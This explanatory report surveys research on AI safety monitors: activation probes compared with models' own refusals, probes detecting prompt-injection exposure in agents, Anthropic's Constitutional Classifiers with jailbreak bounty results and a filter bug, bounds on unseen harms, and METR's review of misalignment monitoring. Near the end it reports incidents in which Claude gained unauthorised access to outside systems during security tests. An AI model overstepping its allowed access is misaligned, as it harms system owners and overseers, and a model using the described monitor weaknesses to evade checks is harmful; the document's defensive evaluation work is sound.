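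Kramár and colleagues used a version of this approach. They chose thresholds that minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with the most weight on false alarms for ordinary requests. Gao didn't measure the downsides of reviewing or blocking requests, so the audit doesn't show which monitors would be worth using.

### Comparing a probe with the model's own refusals

A monitor for harmful requests adds little if it catches only requests the model would refuse anyway. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore used the model's own refusals as the benchmark in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They tested 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts. The harmful prompts were disguised with slang, persuasive excuses or jailbreak-style wrappers, and the harmless ones contained alarming words or similar wrappers.

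The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers set every monitor's threshold so that the monitor flagged as many harmless prompts as the model refused. They tested 38 activation-based detectors, including versions of Latent Guard, which compares a prompt's activations with the averages for harmful and harmless prompts. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

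| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe, at the end of the request | 32% |
| Text classifier trained on the same examples as the probe | 33% |
| Latent Guard, just before the reply | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

All the activation monitors had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary prompts like those used for training, so that test could not have revealed these differences.

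Latent Guard caught more just before the reply, but at that point it mostly detected the model's decision to refuse. Mishra and colleagues showed this by comparing pairs of models on prompts that one refused and the other answered. For each model, they measured how well its Latent Guard score predicted its own refusals, using AUROC, then added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. If both scores depended only on the prompt, the result would be 0, because whatever raised one AUROC would lower the other equally. The median was 0.05 at the end of the request and 0.42 just before the reply, compared with 0.49 for the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal.

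The same pattern held across the 38 detectors. Those with a value of 0.25 or above clearly beat the model's refusals, while those at 0.18 or below did not. Training a probe on more examples labelled harmful or harmless reduced the share it caught just before the reply, from 40% with 100 examples per class to 30% with 2,000.

The researchers identified refusals by searching replies for a list of phrases, which may also account for much of the gain. In a sample of 135 replies that this method counted as answers to harmful prompts, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals that used none of the listed phrases.

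The paper's title is too pessimistic in one respect, because two detectors that each catch a third of harmful prompts can still be useful together if they catch different ones. The monitor's usefulness depends on how many harmful prompts it catches among those the model answers.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compares how often monitors catch harmful requests that a model refuses and those it answers. It used 647 harmful requests, each worded in three ways. The model, Gemma-4-31B, answered 12 of them when they were blunt and 340 when they were indirect. At its threshold, each monitor flagged 1% of 10,000 ordinary messages. On the indirect requests, a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.91 caught 67% of those the model refused but only 21% of those it answered. All seven main monitors, including four text classifiers, caught a larger share of the refused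 requests than of the answered ones.

The monitors often missed the same requests, so combining them helped little. Pairs that raised an alarm when either monitor did had to share an FPR budget of 1%, and none beat the best single monitor. Retraining helped more. When Karne trained one text classifier on all three wordings of harmful requests, along with similarly varied harmless ones, the classifier caught 89% of the answered requests instead of 24%.

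### Exposure to an attack and acting on it

Probes on agents can also detect something other than what the operator cares about. *Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) again studied hidden instructions in AgentDojo with Qwen2.5-7B. The main test had 40 cases without an attack, 99 in which the agent saw an attacker's instruction but didn't follow it, and 141 in which it followed the instruction.

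Sinha first trained a probe to distinguish the 141 unsafe cases from all the others. It flagged all 141 before the agent acted, but it also flagged all 99 cases in which the agent resisted an attack and 18 of the 40 without an attack. The probe had mainly learned to detect exposure to an attack, with an AUROC of 1.000 for distinguishing resisted attacks from no attack but only 0.67 for predicting which attacks would succeed.

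That may be enough if an alarm removes the suspicious text. If an alarm stops the agent, 41% of the stops in attacked cases would interrupt an agent that was going to resist the attack.

Training only on attacked cases worked better. A new probe predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUROC of 0.853, and a text classifier trained on the same cases reached 0.855. When no user task appeared in both the training and test sets, the figures fell to 0.795 and 0.780. The training data therefore mattered more than access to activations. Qwen reached only 0.615 when asked to predict whether it would comply.

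An alarm built on even the better probe would flag 34% of the attacks that the agent resisted if it were set to catch 90% of the successful ones. Sinha didn't measure false alarms on tasks without an attack. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.57 on other styles of attack, while a simpler probe, which compares activations with the average for each class, held up better at 0.76.

The mixture of training cases affected other models differently. For Mistral-7B, a probe trained to separate unsafe cases from all others could predict which attacks would succeed, but it tended to score resisted attacks below cases with no attack. For OLMo-2-7B, a probe trained the same way detected both exposure to an attack and the attack's success. A single AUROC over all cases would not show these differences, so Sinha recommends reporting exposure and action separately.

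Raghav found a similar problem in the probe for leaked secrets. Just after the agent read the secret, the probe flagged 97% to 100% of disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. It mostly detected that the agent was about to share the secret, so an operator would need another check to tell whether the rules allowed it.

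## Safety filters measured on live traffic

When a safety filter in a public product raises an alarm, it blocks the answer. The developer can therefore measure how many users the filter turns away and how much computing it adds, and can pay people to test how much harmful help still gets through. Anthropic has published all three measurements for its Constitutional Classifiers, which it built to stop its Claude models from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

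### What the filters read

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, in which one fine-tuned language model reads the user's prompt and can block it. Another reads Claude's answer as it appears and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the classifier stops the answer. The user has already seen the text up to that point, so a classifier that stops a harmful answer late has partly failed.

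The constitution is a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with buying restricted chemicals. A language model wrote training examples for the entries, and the researchers added translations, paraphrases and imitations of known attacks. They can edit the list and generate new examples to cover a new danger or reduce refusals.

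### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

The researchers first asked people to find a universal jailbreak for a prototype, meaning a single way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field. Over two months, 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which contained qualifying answers to all ten questions.

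But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A filter that refused everything would have done even better in the human test, so the test result means little without the refusal rate.

The human test revealed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. Because of a programming error, users could receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. One report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak until the researchers traced it to this error.

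To reduce refusals, they expanded the list of permitted content, reset the thresholds and trained on more varied examples. They also built the filters from a smaller model to use less compute, and wrote a new constitution that covered only chemical weapons.

| | Prototype | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden content | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons |
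| Refusals on live traffic | About 44% | 0.38 points more than without filters |
| Prepared attacks blocked | 99.5% | Over 95% |
| Same attacks blocked without filters | About 86% | 14% |
| Human testing in the paper | No universal jailbreak | None |

The 99.5% and 95% figures are not comparable because they were measured on different sets of prepared attacks. The prototype was tested on a sample of the participants' own prompts, many of which they had reworded so much that even an unfiltered model gave little harmful detail.

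The revised version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run Claude. It refused much less traffic than the prototype, partly because its constitution forbade less. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the filters refused about 1.74% of traffic, down from 44%, though nobody had attacked this version specifically.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, reports that the rise of 0.38 percentage points was not statistically significant. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, this is 19 extra refusals. Filters placed around an unchanged model can only add refusals, so the lack of significance is no reason to treat the rise as zero. If the filters blocked exactly those 19 conversations, the 95% interval for the added rate is 0.23% to 0.59%. Sharma and colleagues also found a more noticeable increase for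 questions about chemistry, which the average does not show.

### Prepared attacks and persistent people

On the prepared attacks, the revised filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. But an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker would have a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and a 99% chance in 100. A universal jailbreak is harder, since the same approach has to work on every question. No single alteration in the prepared set got answers to all ten questions, which Sharma and colleagues took as a sign that the filters also protect against universal jailbreaks.

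A week-long public demonstration in February 2025 tested that, again with questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, 339 participants got past at least one of eight questions. Together they spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

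The demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader showed participants when they had succeeded, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them. Even so, the filters gave less protection against people who had a week to attack them than results on the prepared set had suggested.

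### What the successor changed

An answer that looks harmless alone may be plainly harmful when read with the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the separate filters with an exchange classifier that reads the prompt and answer together. It seemed to resist attacks better but used 50% more compute.

They then added a first filter that uses less compute. It checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the larger classifier, much as Kramár and colleagues backed up their probe with a language model. In the final system, the first filter is a linear probe on Claude's activations, and the system decides whether to block based on a weighted average of the probe's and the larger classifier's scores.

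A simple calculation reproduces the compute saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Suppose the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange. In the first two-stage version, the first filter was a language model that used about a third of a unit and passed 10% of traffic to the larger classifier, for a total of about 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055 units, or one eighth as much.

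| System | Computing cost, earlier system = 100 | Live refusals | Serious weaknesses found | Per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, separate filters | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) |

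An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got more than five of the eight target questions answered, each in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated as if attempts were independent.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that its final system increases computing by roughly 1%, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters.

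The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's post suggests. The post reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper. In the new comparison, the earlier design refused 0.073%, which makes the drop 32%. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The 0.05% comes from a month of shadow deployment, in which a filter normally scores real conversations without interfering. The figure therefore measures how often the filter would refuse, but not whether users would rephrase their questions or give up.

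Prepared data gave a usable estimate of the refusal rate. The researchers set the main thresholds of the first three systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the systems then refused 0.036% to 0.073% of live traffic. Classifiers with the same overall rate can still differ in which users they affect. When the researchers set the probe and the other classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the others did.

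The evidence on resistance to attack is weaker. Testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 1,736 hours, but if that system were exactly as vulnerable as the earlier design, a result at least this favourable would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The rewards, the questions and the protected model also changed between some of the tests.

No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for either two-stage system. Experts outside the programme found some for the version without the probe, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools.

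### What zero recorded harms can mean

The calculation that gave the number of safe cases needed to set a threshold also limits how common unseen harms can be. If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of ending in harm, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of seeing none, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 trials produce no harm, the upper bound on the harm rate is 0.3%. For a random sample of a million conversations with no harmful ones, the bound is three per million, so a product with a billion conversations a year could still have up to 3,000 harmful ones.

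The bound is valid only if the trials it counts are independent. None of the prototype's 183 active testers found a universal jailbreak, so the bound on the chance that another tester with similar skill, time and rewards would find one is about 1.6%. For the final system, counting all 198,000 attempts as independent trials would give a bound of 0.0015%. But one person may spend thousands of attempts on variations of a single idea, so the true bound is much higher.

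In paid testing, the developer knows how many people attacked the filter and can grade the responses they got. On live traffic, it doesn't know the number of serious attempts, a, or the chance, d, that it would notice a success. If the filter misses a share m of the attempts, the expected number of recorded harms is a · m · d. If no harms are recorded, the developer can conclude only that this product is probably below 3.

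| Serious attempts | Chance of noticing a success | 95% upper bound on the share missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 20 | 100% | 14% |
| 20 | 10% | No bound |

In the last row, a filter that blocked nothing would still have no missed attacks on record 12% of the time. Low base rates make most alarms false, and they also make missed attacks hard to count. Attempts do occur on Claude, since Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. But we can't tell from these cases how many attempts the company missed.

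The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an accidental gap in Anthropic's filtering from May 2025 to April 2026. On the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers, a setting had switched off both the biological filters and the logging of their alarms. About 50,000 people had access.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search every message these people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from the company's own teams or from attack exercises. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few touched on knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

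If the filters had been running, the same eleven months would have looked like evidence that they worked. The record can't be used to judge a filter, because either too few contractors attempted serious misuse or the later search was too weak. Filters could still be useful on Claude.ai, since contractors doing paid work may be much less likely to attempt misuse than some members of the public.

A search for incidents can miss some if it doesn't cover all the relevant transcripts. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents, found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this scan left out a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January, which the company found only in August. A wider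 search of about 481 million transcripts then found no others of similar severity.

### METR's review

The same difficulty applies to monitors that watch the AI itself for harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of a catastrophe from misalignment as low, where misalignment means that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. It makes separate arguments about whether the models could covertly do serious damage, whether they are misaligned, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them.

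METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) also gave a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because safeguards or alignment training would have prevented a catastrophe. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

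The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it, but Jurkovic and colleagues state that the company made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change.

A low risk of catastrophe doesn't show that a monitor is effective. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 0.1% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of trying if it is capable. The risk is 1 in 100,000 with a monitor that would miss 10% of such attempts, and 9 in 100,000 with one that would miss 90%. Both risks are so low that a company using either monitor would almost certainly see no catastrophe. If a later model has a 50% chance of being capable, and nothing else changes, the risk is 0.5% with the better monitor and 4.5% with the worse one.
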